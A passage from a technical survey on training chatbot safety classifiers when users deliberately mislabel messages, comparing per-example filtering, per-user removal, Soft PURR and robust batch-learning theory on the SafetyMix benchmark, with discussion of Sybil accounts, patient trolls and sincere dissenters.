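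Without such restrictions the problem has no general solution. *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (Im and Grigas, 2023) proves this by describing two worlds that produce identical labels. In both worlds, users label a disputed message "unsafe" exactly half the time. In the first, the message is 83% likely to be unsafe, and users call it safe in 40% of the cases where it is unsafe. In the second, it is 17% likely to be unsafe, and users call it unsafe in 40% of the cases where it is safe. The best guess is therefore "unsafe" in the first world and "safe" in the second, but collecting more labels wouldn't help to tell which world is the real one. Adding messages whose true class is certain doesn't help either, because users may lie about those at a different rate.

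Im and Grigas show that if a + b can be as high as ρ for some messages, every method has a worst case in which its error is at least ρ/16 above the best possible, or five percentage points when ρ = 0.8. They also show that, with plenty of data, the extra error from ordinary training without correction is at most proportional to ρ. They conclude that more sophisticated methods aren't needed unless the developer can make further assumptions. *Label Noise* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion for problems with more than two classes.

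This advice is weaker than it sounds. When error is the share of wrong answers, the upper limit for ordinary training is 3ρ. At ρ = 0.8 that is 240 percentage points, so the limit rules out nothing. A worst-case result also gives little information about the particular lies a developer is likely to meet. Methods for text-dependent lies usually add outside help. *Learning with Bounded Instance- and Label-dependent Label Noise* (2017), for example, puts a ceiling on each flip rate and has human experts correct some of the labels.

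The impossibility proof assumes that the developer sees only messages and labels, so it applies to any method that uses only those. A developer who also knows which user gave each label may be able to tell the two worlds apart. The disputed message is probably an insult if the users who labeled it safe also labeled "i hate you" safe.

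## Filtering suspicious labels one at a time

A developer who keeps no record of who gave each label can still look for labels that don't fit the message. Ju and colleagues tested three ways of doing this on SafetyMix. These per-example methods decide how far to trust each label using only the label and its message. Two compare the label with a held-out prediction and, if the two disagree, either flip the label or remove the message. The third, soft bootstrapping, keeps every message but trains on a blend of the user's label and the classifier's prediction.

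### Flipping and removal

The procedure has four steps:

1. Use k-fold cross-validation to get a held-out prediction for each of the 200 training messages. The validation set decides when to stop training each of the k models.
2. Where a prediction disagrees with the user's label, flip the label or remove the message.
3. Train another model on the corrected training set, and use it to correct the validation set in the same way.
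4. Train the final classifier on the corrected training set, with the corrected validation set for early stopping.

With k = 4, this takes six rounds of training instead of one. Here is what step 2 might do to four messages in a run with master trolls. The probabilities are invented:

| Message | User and label | Held-out probability of "unsafe" | Flipping | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It must be peaceful in your head, with so little going on" | Master troll: safe | 0.85 | Becomes "unsafe" | Removed |
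| "You're all snakes hiding in the grass" | Master troll: safe | 0.35 | Stays "safe" | Kept |
| "hi how are you?" | Helper: safe | 0.05 | Stays "safe" | Kept |
| "Your whole family is a joke" | Helper: unsafe | 0.40 | Becomes "safe" | Removed |

Both versions deal with the first message but miss the second, because the snakes also led the held-out model to the wrong label. Flipping the fourth message's correct label is worse than removing it, because flipping leaves a false label in the data.

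Since a label can only be safe or unsafe, flipping one that disagrees with the held-out prediction makes it match. The other labels already match, so after step 2 every label is the held-out model's prediction. The users' own labels then affect the result only through their influence on the held-out models.

### Soft bootstrapping

Reed, Lee and colleagues (2014), in *Training Deep Neural Networks on Noisy Labels with Bootstrapping*, proposed a gentler correction that needs no extra models. For each message, the classifier trains on this loss:

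loss = −Σₖ [β × tₖ + (1 − β) × qₖ] × log qₖ

The sum runs over the two classes. For each class k, tₖ is 1 if the user chose that label and 0 otherwise, and qₖ is the probability the classifier currently gives that label. Reed et al. and Ju et al. both omit the minus sign, which must be a mistake. The logarithm of a probability is negative, so without it the classifier could lower its loss by giving the user's label almost no probability.

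The number β sets how much weight the user's label gets. At β = 1 the classifier is trained in the standard way, and at β = 0 it learns only from its own predictions. Suppose a troll labels "i hate you" safe, the classifier gives it a 90% chance of being unsafe, and β = 0.8. The target for "safe" is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.82, and the target for "unsafe" is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. The loss is −(0.82 × ln 0.1 + 0.18 × ln 0.9), or about 1.91, compared with 2.30 in standard training.

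This false label still pushes the classifier in the wrong direction, but less strongly. The push, measured by how fast the loss changes with the classifier's raw score (the log-odds of "unsafe"), falls from 0.90 to 0.68 in this example. If a helper had correctly labeled the same message unsafe, the push toward "unsafe" would have risen slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. The method therefore reinforces the classifier's confident predictions, which helps only if those predictions are mostly right.

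In Reed and colleagues' original experiments, soft bootstrapping was only slightly better than standard training overall. On handwritten digits, it worked best with β = 0.95, which changes the labels little. A "hard" version, which rounds the classifier's prediction to 0 or 1 before blending, did better. For recognising emotions in faces, accuracy was 85.3% with standard training, 85.6% with the soft version and 86.8% with the hard one. SafetyMix includes only the soft version. *L2B* (2022) also criticises using one fixed β for every example, because this doesn't stop the model from eventually fitting the false labels.

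### Results on SafetyMix

The table gives error rates, with oracle removal as the target to aim for:

| Trolls in the run | Standard training | Flipping | Removal | Soft bootstrapping | Oracle removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 6% | 5% | 4% | 4% |
| Troll | 31% | 23% | 19% | 24% | 8% |
| Master troll | 29% | 20% | 18% | 28% | 5% |
| Lazy troll | 16% | 11% | 8% | 19% | 6% |
| Safe troll | 21% | 18% | 20% | 16% | 6% |
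| Unsafe troll | 22% | 17% | 21% | 19% | 5% |

Removal worked best against the three types that mislabel in both directions, and with lazy trolls it came close to the oracle. It barely helped against safe and unsafe trolls. Soft bootstrapping did best with safe trolls but made results worse with lazy ones. None of the three methods helped against gaslight trolls, which have their own section. A developer doesn't know which type is present, so removal is probably the safest choice of the three methods. Its highest error in the table is 21%, compared with 23% for flipping and 28% for soft bootstrapping.

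When everyone was honest, filtering added little error: the rate was 6% with flipping, 5% with removal and 4% with soft bootstrapping, against 4% with no treatment. Ju and colleagues attribute the increases to some helpers' labels being wrongly treated as false. Differences this small may also be due to chance, and the soft bootstrapping results average only five runs instead of ten.

Flipping and removal flag the same labels, so they have the same precision and recall. With ordinary trolls, precision was 57% and recall 68%. About 80 of the 200 labels are false in such a run, so the filter caught about 54 of them and also flagged about 41 correct ones. The next table does this calculation for every type, still assuming that half the messages are unsafe:

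| Trolls in the run | False labels at the start | Precision / recall | False labels after removal | False labels after flipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Troll | 80 of 200 (40%) | 57% / 68% | 26 of 105 (24%) | 67 of 200 (33%) |
| Master troll | 80 of 200 (40%) | 55% / 63% | 30 of 108 (27%) | 71 of 200 (35%) |
| Lazy troll | 40 of 200 (20%) | 56% / 91% | 4 of 135 (3%) | 32 of 200 (16%) |
| Safe troll | 50 of 200 (25%) | 52% / 49% | 26 of 153 (17%) | 48 of 200 (24%) |
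| Unsafe troll | 50 of 200 (25%) | 59% / 56% | 22 of 153 (14%) | 41 of 200 (21%) |

When the trolls are lazy, removing suspicious labels leaves nearly clean data but also discards 29 correct labels. With ordinary trolls, it discards almost half the training set, and a quarter of the remaining labels are still false.

Flipping reduces the number of false labels only if its precision is above 50%, since each wrong flip cancels a right one. With safe trolls its precision is 52%, so it removes a net two false labels out of 50. These counts don't predict that flipping would give lower error than removal, but it did with both safe and unsafe trolls, possibly because it keeps all 200 messages. The gap with safe trolls is only two points, though.

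### The models doing the checking learned from the trolls too

Flipping replaces every label with a held-out prediction, so the last column of that table also shows how often the held-out models were wrong. Each figure is within six points of the error from standard training with the same trolls, which means the models checking the labels were about as unreliable as the classifier they were meant to fix. Compared with standard training, they did worst when the data included master trolls, whose subtle insults appear in the training data but not in the test set.

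Cross-validation solves only part of the problem. Without it, a model can memorise the wrong labels it is meant to catch. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers until they had fitted at least 99% of the wrong labels, and comparing the classifiers' predictions with the labels then caught at most 1% of the errors. Cross-validation keeps the label being checked out of the model's training data, but the model is still trained on the same trolls' labels on similar messages.

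The filter therefore works best when it is least needed. With lazy trolls, most labels on every kind of message are correct, and recall was 91%. Safe trolls produce only slightly more false labels, but recall fell to 49%. All their false labels are on unsafe messages, so half the labels on those messages are wrong and the held-out models have little evidence of the correct label.

One-directional errors cause similar trouble outside SafetyMix. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) examines 400,000 scanned documents in 16 categories, whose labels annotators checked by hand over about two years. Among the 40,000 test documents, 11.8% had a wrong or doubtful label. Models trained on the collection's own labels caught only 23.5% to 38.4% of these when every disagreement between model and label was flagged, as in SafetyMix.

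Confident learning, a more cautious rule, flags an example only if the model gives another class a probability that is unusually high for that class. It caught 10.5% to 22.8% of the errors. The errors had a pattern that the models could learn. For instance, 84% of the documents labeled "letter" that annotators moved to another category were memos. The model with the highest accuracy on the original labels found the fewest errors under confident learning, so a developer shouldn't choose a checking model by how well it agrees with users.

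### A validation set with false labels

The validation set has the same problem, and Ju and colleagues used it both for early stopping and to choose settings such as β.

Toner (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, argues that in many settings accuracy on noisy validation labels gives near-optimal stopping, provided that they come from the same distribution as the noisy training labels. SafetyMix meets that condition, but its validation set has only 24 messages. When 40% of labels are flipped at random, a classifier that classifies 95% of messages correctly agrees with 59% of the labels on average, and one that classifies 70% correctly agrees with 54%. On 24 messages, that is a difference of about one message, which chance can easily reverse. If users lie in only one direction, more validation data might not help, because the better classifier can have the lower score.

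Step 3 doesn't fix this, because after flipping or removal, every label left in the validation set matches the prediction of the model that corrected it. That model would score 100% on this set no matter how many mistakes it makes. Early stopping in step 4 then selects the version of the final classifier whose predictions best match that model's.

One way to avoid the problem is to do without a validation set. Yuan, Feng and Liu (2025), in *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data*, track how many of the model's predictions on the training data change from one pass to the next. This number tends to reach a minimum just before the model starts fitting false labels heavily, so they stop training there. Without a validation set, the 24 messages can also be used for training.

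### What newer work has changed

Filtering with held-out predictions is still in use, but recent results suggest that it often isn't worth the data it costs. Shevchenko and Bruches (2026), in *Data filtering methods for training language models*, applied confident learning with k = 4 to three collections of Russian text and retrained a classifier on what was left:

| Task | Training examples | Removed | F1 before | F1 after | F1 after removing as many at random |
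|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion in forum posts | 49,123 | 4% | 93.5 | 93.2 | 93.3 |
| Whether a sentence is acceptable Russian | 8,524 | 18% | 66.4 | 62.6 | 61.0 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 2,337 | 35% | 64.4 | 65.8 | 52.3 |

On the two smaller collections, removing the examples the filter chose left a better classifier than removing random ones. But filtering beat using the unfiltered data only once, by 1.3 points on a test set of about 290 examples, which could be luck. The second task is the most worrying for safety, because 1,289 of the 1,567 removed examples came from the rarer class, "unacceptable". In a chatbot's data the rarer class is unsafe messages, so a filter that behaved the same way would delete many of the examples the classifier most needs.

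Li and colleagues avoid training extra models. They calculate how each example would change the network's weights and compare the pattern of changes with the average pattern for each class. They flag an example if its pattern fits better under a different label. On images with labels from real annotators, the method caught 31% to 72% of the errors with at least 94% precision, even after the model had memorised them. In nine tests on text, it also beat other scores that use only the finished model. The results are preliminary, though, and the class averages still come from the labels being checked.

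A bigger change is to have a pretrained large language model (LLM) check the labels. It wasn't trained on these users' labels, so their lies can't mislead it. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) had four LLMs relabel four datasets about whether a text agrees with its source, and asked experts to settle the disagreements. The LLMs disagreed with 17.5% to 39.4% of the original labels, but only 28% to 62% of those disagreements were label errors. When the LLMs' confidence was above 95%, more than two thirds of the disagreements were label errors. They then retrained a classifier after either flipping or removing only the labels in these high-confidence cases. Both helped, but flipping helped more, the reverse of what happened with ordinary trolls in SafetyMix. This makes sense given the 50% rule, since flipping works better when a high share of the flagged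 labels are wrong.

Developers of safety classifiers already work this way. *Protect* (2025) uses a stronger model to relabel public safety data, from safe to unsafe and vice versa. *DT-Guard* (2026) compares an LLM's labels with the original ones, then adds several rounds of voting and expert review. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hide and Seek in Noise Labels*, use an LLM only for labels that two small models flag as suspicious. They still train on the LLM's labels with a loss that tolerates errors, because even GPT-4 couldn't label every example correctly.

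LLMs also make mistakes, and some of these are systematic. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that on one dataset of chatbot answers, an LLM was only 74.9% accurate at labeling whether answers fitted their sources. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) shows that typos and informal spelling make LLMs more likely to call a neutral text socially biased than to call a biased text neutral, though the effect was much weaker in the most robust models. If safety judgments are skewed the same way, the filter would change correct "safe" labels to "unsafe" for people who type carelessly. *Towards Generalizable Generic Harmful Speech Datasets for Implicit Hate Speech Detection* (2025) relabels hate speech with GPT-4o but notes that GPT-4 can overlook implicit hate and misread sarcasm. Newer models may well do better.

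If the developer flips every label that an LLM disagrees with, the final classifier learns only the LLM's opinions, and the users' labels have no effect. Flipping only the labels that the LLM confidently disagrees with keeps the users' labels where the LLM is unsure. Those cases are likely to be veiled insults and new slang, where a troll's label is also hardest to tell from an honest one.

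## Judging users by their whole record

One label on a veiled insult gives a developer little evidence, but the same user has usually labelled other messages too. Per-user methods count how many of a user's labels differ from the held-out predictions.

Suppose the predictions disagree with 20% of a helper's labels and 70% of a troll's. A developer who judges every label separately will reject 20% of the helper's labels and accept 30% of the troll's. A developer who rejects any user with more than half of their labels in dispute makes fewer mistakes as the record gets longer:

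| Labels per user | Helpers wrongly rejected | Trolls missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 30% |
| 3 | 10% | 22% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 15% |
| 20 | 0.06% | 5% |

These figures are based on the assumption that the disagreements are independent, like coin tosses. But a model that misclassifies one of a user's messages will probably misclassify similar ones, so ten labels on one subject are weaker evidence about the user than ten on different subjects.

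The gap between helpers and trolls was also narrower in SafetyMix. With ordinary trolls, the held-out models disagreed with 68% of the false labels and about 34% of the correct ones. Since 80% of a troll's labels are false, the models disagreed with roughly 34% of a helper's labels and 61% of a troll's. At those rates, rejecting users when the models disagree with more than half of their ten labels would wrongly reject about 8% of helpers and miss about 34% of trolls.

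### Three ways to use the record

The simplest method is per-user removal. Ju and colleagues discard everything from a user if more than a fraction θ of that user's labels disagree with the held-out predictions. This requires no more models than per-example removal, but it does require a record of who gave each label.

Per-user removal throws away a troll's correct labels, and it keeps all the false labels of a troll who stays below θ. The combined method adds per-example removal. After discarding users above θ, it checks each remaining label and removes those that disagree with the predictions. This second check removes some of the false labels from trolls below θ, so the developer can set a more lenient θ.

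Soft PURR, short for "soft per-user robust removal", scores each example instead of passing a verdict on the user:

score(x) = α × f(x) + (1 − α) × g(the same user's other examples)

f(x) = y × p + (1 − y) × (1 − p)

Here p is the held-out probability that the message is unsafe and y is the user's label, so f is the model's probability for that label. The function g averages f over the user's other examples. The developer removes any example that scores below a threshold.

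Suppose a user marks "Did you get dressed in the dark?" safe, and the held-out model gives it a 60% chance of being unsafe, so f = 0.4. Let α and the threshold both be 0.5. The label scores 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6 and stays if it came from a helper whose other labels average 0.8, but it scores 0.375 and is removed if it came from a troll whose other labels average 0.35. Per-example removal would discard it in both cases. The troll's useful labels can still stay. If the same troll correctly marks "hi how are you?" safe and the model gives that a 5% chance of being unsafe, the label scores 0.65 and stays.

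At α = 1 only the label itself counts, so Soft PURR with a threshold of one half becomes per-example removal. At α = 0 only the user's other labels count. Ju and colleagues later write that α = 0 gives the per-example method, which contradicts their formula. They probably swapped the two values.

They tuned these settings on the small validation set, which also contains false labels, so the chosen values may have been far from the best.

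### Results on SafetyMix

The table gives error rates, with per-example removal for comparison:

| Trolls in the run | Standard training | Per-example removal | Per-user removal | Combined method | Soft PURR | Oracle removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 5% | 6% | 5% | 4% | 4% |
| Troll | 31% | 19% | 23% | 12% | 15% | 8% |
| Master troll | 29% | 18% | 23% | 11% | 14% | 5% |
| Lazy troll | 16% | 8% | 13% | 8% | 9% | 6% |
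| Safe troll | 21% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 17% | 6% |
| Unsafe troll | 22% | 21% | 21% | 10% | 21% | 5% |

Ju and colleagues conclude that user-based methods work best. This is true of the combined method, whose error averages about 10% over the five troll types, compared with 17% for per-example removal. It had the lowest error of the filtering methods for every type, tied with per-example removal for lazy trolls. Soft PURR averages 15%.

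Per-user removal on its own doesn't support the headline claim. It averaged 20%, did worse than per-example removal with trolls, master trolls and lazy trolls, and matched it with the other two user types. The evidence therefore favours combining a user's record with a check on each label, and gives no reason to replace the check with the record.

Ju and colleagues explain the weak result by saying that it is too severe to remove all of a user's examples when some of the labels are correct. This can't be the main reason, because oracle removal also discards everything the trolls sent and had an error of only 5% to 8%. Missed trolls probably did more damage. The next table estimates what each method left in the training set, using the precision and recall that Ju and colleagues report and assuming, as before, that half the messages are unsafe:

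| Trolls in the run | Per-user removal: precision / recall | False labels left | Combined: precision / recall | False labels left | Soft PURR: precision / recall | False labels left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Troll | 67% / 69% | 25 of 118 | 54% / 83% | 14 of 77 | 52% / 95% | 4 of 54 |
| Master troll | 68% / 64% | 29 of 125 | 55% / 79% | 17 of 85 | 55% / 84% | 13 of 78 |
| Lazy troll | 53% / 59% | 16 of 155 | 46% / 86% | 6 of 125 | 39% / 96% | 2 of 102 |
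| Safe troll | 48% / 95% | 3 of 101 | 40% / 96% | 2 of 80 | 23% / 6% | 47 of 187 |
| Unsafe troll | 52% / 95% | 3 of 109 | 44% / 97% | 2 of 90 | 56% / 27% | 37 of 176 |

With ordinary trolls, per-user removal caught 69% of the false labels, close to the 66% of trolls caught in the earlier calculation with ten labels. About a fifth of the remaining labels were false.

Per-user removal's figures for safe and unsafe trolls are hard to explain. If it removed 95% of the false labels and left about 100 messages, it did nearly the same thing as oracle removal, yet its error was 20% or 21% instead of 5% or 6%. The combined method left a smaller training set that was about as clean, but had half the error of per-user removal. Ju and colleagues say the precision and recall come from "the best performing models", so they may reflect better runs than the average errors do. Either way, a developer shouldn't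 count on per-user removal to find 95% of such trolls.

Soft PURR does the opposite. It removed almost all the false labels from trolls and lazy trolls, along with many correct ones, but hardly any from safe trolls. About half of a safe troll's labels are correct, which keeps the average score g high. Ju and colleagues write that Soft PURR finds fewer trolls and generally removes fewer examples than the other methods, but their figures support this only for trolls who always give the same label. With ordinary trolls, it discarded nearly three quarters of the training set, which may be why its error was higher than the combined method's even though the labels it kept were cleaner.

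None of the three helped with gaslight trolls.

### What the theory guarantees

Statisticians study the same problem under the name "learning from untrusted batches", where a batch is one user's data. Most batches are honest, and an adversary who has seen all the honest data can put anything into the rest.

Grouping labels by user helps because a dishonest user has to label like an honest one to avoid removal. Suppose half of careful readers would call a certain kind of joke unsafe, and a fifth of users lie by calling every such joke safe. If the developer can't tell who gave which label, the liars pull the average from 50% down to 40%. Adding users won't help if the same fraction of them lie. Now suppose the developer can group the labels, and each user has labelled 100 of these jokes. Nearly all honest users will have called between 40 and 60 of them unsafe. A liar has to call about 40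 unsafe to avoid removal, so the liars together can lower the average by only about two points. With ten jokes per user, the honest range is about two to eight, and the liars can lower the average by about six points.

In general, the harm from bad users is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels per user. Qiao and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, proved this for estimating frequencies, such as how often each word follows a given phrase in people's text messages. If a fraction ε of users are bad, each user supplies k samples and honest users' habits differ from the average by at most η, their method has an error of order η + ε/√k. They also proved that no method can reliably get the error below 2η + ε/√(2k), even with unlimited users. The guarantee for their method requires fewer than one bad user in 900, although they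 say this limit can be relaxed slightly.

A later paper, *A General Method for Robust Learning from Batches* (Jain and Orlitsky, 2020), covers classifiers and tolerates many more bad users, allowing up to 40% of batches to be bad. Its method compares the share of each batch that falls into a given set, such as insults marked safe, with the median share over all batches. It removes batches too far from the median until the remaining ones are consistent. At the 40% limit, it keeps at least 93% of the honest batches. However, the paper gives an efficient algorithm only for classifiers that take a single number and label certain ranges of it positive, which is far simpler than classifying text.

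*On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* (Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues, 2020) gives a method that works as long as fewer than half of the users are bad. It measures how much two users' data differ by finding the classifier with the largest gap between its error rates on the two. A user counts as trusted if this gap is small for at least half of the other users. Because fewer than half are bad, at least one of those similar users must be honest, so training on the trusted user's data can't do much harm even if that user is lying.

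The same work shows that for any method that merges everyone's data without tracking who sent it, there is a case in which the error exceeds α/(8(1 − α)) at least one time in 20, where α is the fraction of bad sources. At α = 0.4 that bound is 8.3%, and more data does not lower it. This is a worst-case result, so per-example filtering may still work in other cases.

These guarantees don't cover SafetyMix, because half of its users are trolls. Qiao and Valiant explain that half is the limit because the bad users could invent their own consistent version of the truth. The two halves of the data would then be symmetrical, with no way to tell which is honest. The combined method still did well on SafetyMix because its trolls don't do this. An ordinary troll labels 20% of messages correctly, so 60% of all the labels are still correct.

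The guarantees also offer little assurance about users with ten labels each. Jain and Orlitsky's method doesn't treat a batch as suspicious if its share is within 3√(ln(6e/β)/n) of the median, where β is the fraction of bad batches and n is the number of examples in each. With β = 0.4 and n = 10, this threshold is about 1.8, and two shares can't differ by more than 1, so the method would never flag anyone. The bound from Konstantinov and colleagues is similarly weak. With 20 users, eight of them bad, and 95% confidence, one term of the bound stays above five percentage points until each user has given about 76,000 labels. Researchers choose the constants in such proofs to make the proofs work, and real methods often do much better, but a developer can't cite these theorems as assurance for users with few labels.

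A small set of trusted data removes the limit on bad users. Konstantinov and Lampert (2019), in *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, compare each source with the trusted set instead of with the other sources. They choose a weight wᵢ for each source i to minimise

Σᵢ wᵢ × dᵢ + λ × √(Σᵢ wᵢ²/mᵢ)

where dᵢ is the gap between the source and the trusted set, measured in the same way as above, and mᵢ is the number of examples from the source. The weights add up to 1. The sum on the left favours sources that resemble the trusted data, and the square root favours spreading the weight widely so as to use more data. The number λ sets the balance.

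They tested the method on recognising an attribute of animals in pictures, such as whether the animal is black. There were 59 untrusted sources and one trusted source, each with 500 pictures. They corrupted the untrusted sources in six ways, one of which gave every picture the same label, as an unsafe troll would. With 50 of the 59 corrupted, the method did significantly better than training on the trusted pictures alone in 442 of 510 comparisons, and never significantly worse. With all 59 corrupted, it did about as well as training on the trusted pictures alone.

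| | Learns | Bad users allowed | Trusted data | Main obstacle for a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qiao and Valiant | How common each possibility is | Under 1 in 900 | No | Doesn't train a classifier |
| Jain and Orlitsky | A classifier | Up to 40% | No | Efficient only for very simple classifiers |
| Konstantinov and colleagues | A classifier | Under 50% | No | Needs long records from similar users |
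| Konstantinov and Lampert | A classifier | Any share | Yes | Someone must supply the trusted data |

The assumption that users are similar is stronger than it may seem. SafetyMix draws every helper's messages from the same pool, but real users talk about different things. Konstantinov and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Qiao about honest sources that cover different material but agree on how to label it. In that setting, a developer can learn a good classifier for each source but can't reliably learn a single one for all of them.

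### New accounts

If a user has given only one label, there are no other labels to judge them by. Removing the user is then the same as removing that one example, and g in Soft PURR has nothing to average. Recruiting more users doesn't solve this. Konstantinov and colleagues prove that when the fraction of bad sources is fixed, the error can approach the best possible only if the number of examples per source grows.

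The developer could wait to use a new user's labels until the user has given, say, ten. This loses no labels if the user stays, but it wastes the labels of people who try a chatbot once and leave.

A better test takes the length of the record into account. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes one for a website where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer. For each vote, the operators calculate roughly what fraction of past votes on the same pair were at least as high as the new user's, and call this pᵢ. They then combine the user's first j votes into

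M = −2 × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pⱼ)

and flag the user if M is too large to be chance. Suppose every vote by a new user has pᵢ = 0.1, meaning that only about one past voter in ten voted that high. At an overall error rate of 5%, five such votes give M = 23.0, just below the cutoff of 23.2, and six give 27.6, above the cutoff of 26.2. So the test can flag an extreme user after six votes while leaving a mildly unusual one alone for much longer.

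The *Chatbot Arena* paper reports that the test seemed to work well in small trials, and *SciArena* (2025), a similar site for questions about scientific literature, adopted it. The test needs past votes on the same comparison, but each SafetyMix message has only one label. It also detects only unusually high votes. If "unsafe" counts as the higher vote, the test could flag unsafe trolls but never safe trolls, so a developer would have to run it again with "safe" as the higher vote.

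### Many accounts run by one person

Creating many accounts to gain influence is called a Sybil attack. A troll who spreads ten labels over ten accounts leaves ten records with one label each, so the developer is back to the case in the top row of the first table. If the fake accounts outnumber the real ones, the guarantees that rely on an honest majority also fail.

Spammers have done this with labels much like those in SafetyMix. *Spam or ham?* (Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2011) studied four months of votes at a large webmail provider, where users helped train the spam filter by marking messages "spam" or "not spam". Spammers used bots to control large numbers of hijacked accounts and vote "not spam" on spam. The study clustered accounts instead of judging each one alone, and found 1.1 million that the spammers had probably hijacked, with a false positive rate of 0.17%. Its method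 was nearly ten times as effective as existing clustering methods for finding bots that send spam.

People also lie in the other direction, by reporting good content as abusive. In *Attacks against machine learning*, security researcher Elie Bursztein (2018) describes users who do this to harm a competitor or take revenge. He says it happens "in the wild", in a passage reprinted by Machine Learning Times. Such users behave like unsafe trolls, except that they choose their targets.

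Clustering works only while the fake accounts resemble each other. *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026) tests several defences for hospitals that train a shared model without pooling patient records. When all the fake hospitals sent identical updates, a similarity check gave them no weight, and the model's AUC stayed at 0.888 even when 60% of the participants were fake. When each fake added its own random noise, the fakes looked less alike than the real hospitals, and the check failed. The paper proposes verifying participants' identities before they join. That is reasonable for hospitals, but it would put off many people who just want to chat.

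A simpler option is to limit how many labels an account can give in a given period. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) recommends this for sites like Chatbot Arena, because an attacker then has to pay for more accounts. The limit has to be high enough not to hinder honest users. A strict limit would also shorten every user's record, which makes the per-user methods less accurate.

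The limit does little where new accounts cost almost nothing. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examines a blockchain system in which people rate AI agents, and finds that an agent's operator can get around the system's one defence by opening a new account. Removing the ratings that looked fake left many agents with no ratings. A developer who deletes every suspicious account could likewise be left with no labels for a new kind of insult if only new accounts have labelled it.

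### Users who earn trust before lying

SafetyMix doesn't include patient trolls, who label honestly for a while and then lie about the few messages that matter. We can still easily work out how each method would treat them.

With θ at one half, per-user removal would keep a user who lied about four messages in ten, even if the held-out model were perfect. The combined method would still check those four labels separately, but soft PURR could protect them. Suppose a trusted user whose other labels average 0.9 marks an insult safe, and the held-out model gives it an 85% chance of being unsafe. The label has f = 0.15, so per-example removal would discard it, but with α = 0.5 soft PURR scores it 0.525 and keeps it. A developer worried about this can use the combined method, which removes a suspicious label even if the user's record is good.

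The theory is more reassuring because it doesn't assume that liars are obvious. In the method from Konstantinov and colleagues, a bad user who passes the test must have data so close to an honest user's that it can't raise the error much. But this only limits the average error over all messages. If insults against one small group are 1% of messages, a classifier can get all of them wrong and lose only one percentage point of accuracy.

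Timing the checks unpredictably makes such a plan harder. *Chatbot Arena* tests each new user at five randomly chosen points in the first 100 votes, so that nobody can vote honestly until the test is over and then start lying. A developer could also give recent labels more weight than old ones, but this would shorten the effective record.

An attacker can also build a false record with several accounts that vouch for each other. *Fortytwo* (2025) describes a network where AI models rank one another's answers, and it lists this attack as a threat. The network reduces the influence of participants who rank each other highly too often. SafetyMix users don't rate one another, so this check wouldn't transfer directly.

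Attackers can avoid the wait by hijacking old accounts. Some of the webmail accounts that Ramachandran and colleagues studied presumably had years of honest use, and that long record would have made their false votes look more trustworthy.

### People who sincerely disagree

Per-user methods measure disagreement with a model that learned mostly from the majority, so they can mistake a sincere dissenter for a troll. The risk grows with how often the disputed subject comes up in a user's messages. Suppose some users read one type of joke the opposite way from the majority, so the held-out model disagrees with 80% of their labels on those jokes and 20% of their other labels. If one message in ten is such a joke, the model disagrees with 26% of their labels overall, and a rule that rejects anyone with more than half of ten labels in disagreement rejects about 2% of these users. If six messages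 in ten are such jokes, the model disagrees with 56% of their labels, and the rule rejects about 53% of these users. The dissenters who talk most about the subject, and may know it best, are therefore the most likely to be rejected.

Researchers often deliberately build this preference for the majority into their methods. The leaderboard paper proposes finding malicious voters by assuming that honest voters have similar preferences. Konstantinov and Lampert describe their method as suppressing "irrelevant or corrupted data", and in one of their experiments the irrelevant data was entirely honest. They trained a classifier to tell whether reviews of a book were positive, and the method learned to give less weight to reviews of products such as USB drives. This was right for book reviews, but for safety labels the same calculation would give less weight to honest users whose labels differ from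 those in the trusted set, whatever the reason.

*Learning Structured Distributions From Untrusted Batches* (2020) notes that honest users' data can come from slightly different distributions, and Qiao and Valiant's η measures how much these distributions differ. A larger η means a larger unavoidable error, because liars can pass off false labels as honest differences of opinion.

Of the three SafetyMix methods, per-user removal keeps all of a dissenter's labels or none of them. The combined method keeps most dissenters but removes their dissenting labels one by one, which defeats the purpose of asking them. Soft PURR keeps an unusual label if the user's other labels look reliable, but this also protects trolls who have patiently earned trust. With these scores alone, a developer can't make the filter more lenient towards sincere dissenters without also helping those trolls. Before deleting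 a user's data, the developer could have a person read a sample of the disputed messages. This is expensive, but a person may recognise a coherent view where the score only measures disagreement.

Qiao and Valiant mention another option from earlier research, list-decodable learning, which returns several answers instead of one. If only 40% of users can be trusted, the list might have two or three answers, one of which should be close to the truth. With safety labels, this could give the developer one classifier that follows the majority and another that follows a consistent minority. Someone would still have to choose between them. A few trusted labels can show which group is lying, but if both groups are sincere, the developer has to decide whose idea of "unsafe" the chatbot should follow.

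## Comparing several users' labels on the same message

The methods described so far check a user's label against a classifier trained on the same users' labels. A developer can avoid this circularity by showing each message to several users and comparing their labels. The comparison uses only a table of labels, not the text of the messages. The table has a row for each message, a column for each user, and gaps where a user didn't see a message.

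### Majority vote

The simplest way to combine the labels is majority vote, which gives each message the label that most users gave it. If five users each label correctly 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 94% of the time. If they are liars who label correctly only 20% of the time, the majority is right 6% of the time. Adding more such users lowers this further, to less than 1% with 15 users.

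Suppose that 90% of users are trolls who flip 80% of their labels, and the rest are helpers who make mistakes 5% of the time. A majority vote of five users is right on about 13% of messages. A developer who reversed every verdict would be right on the other 87%, so the labels contain plenty of information about which messages are unsafe. To use it well, the developer has to work out which users are trolls.

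### Learning users' habits without knowing the truth

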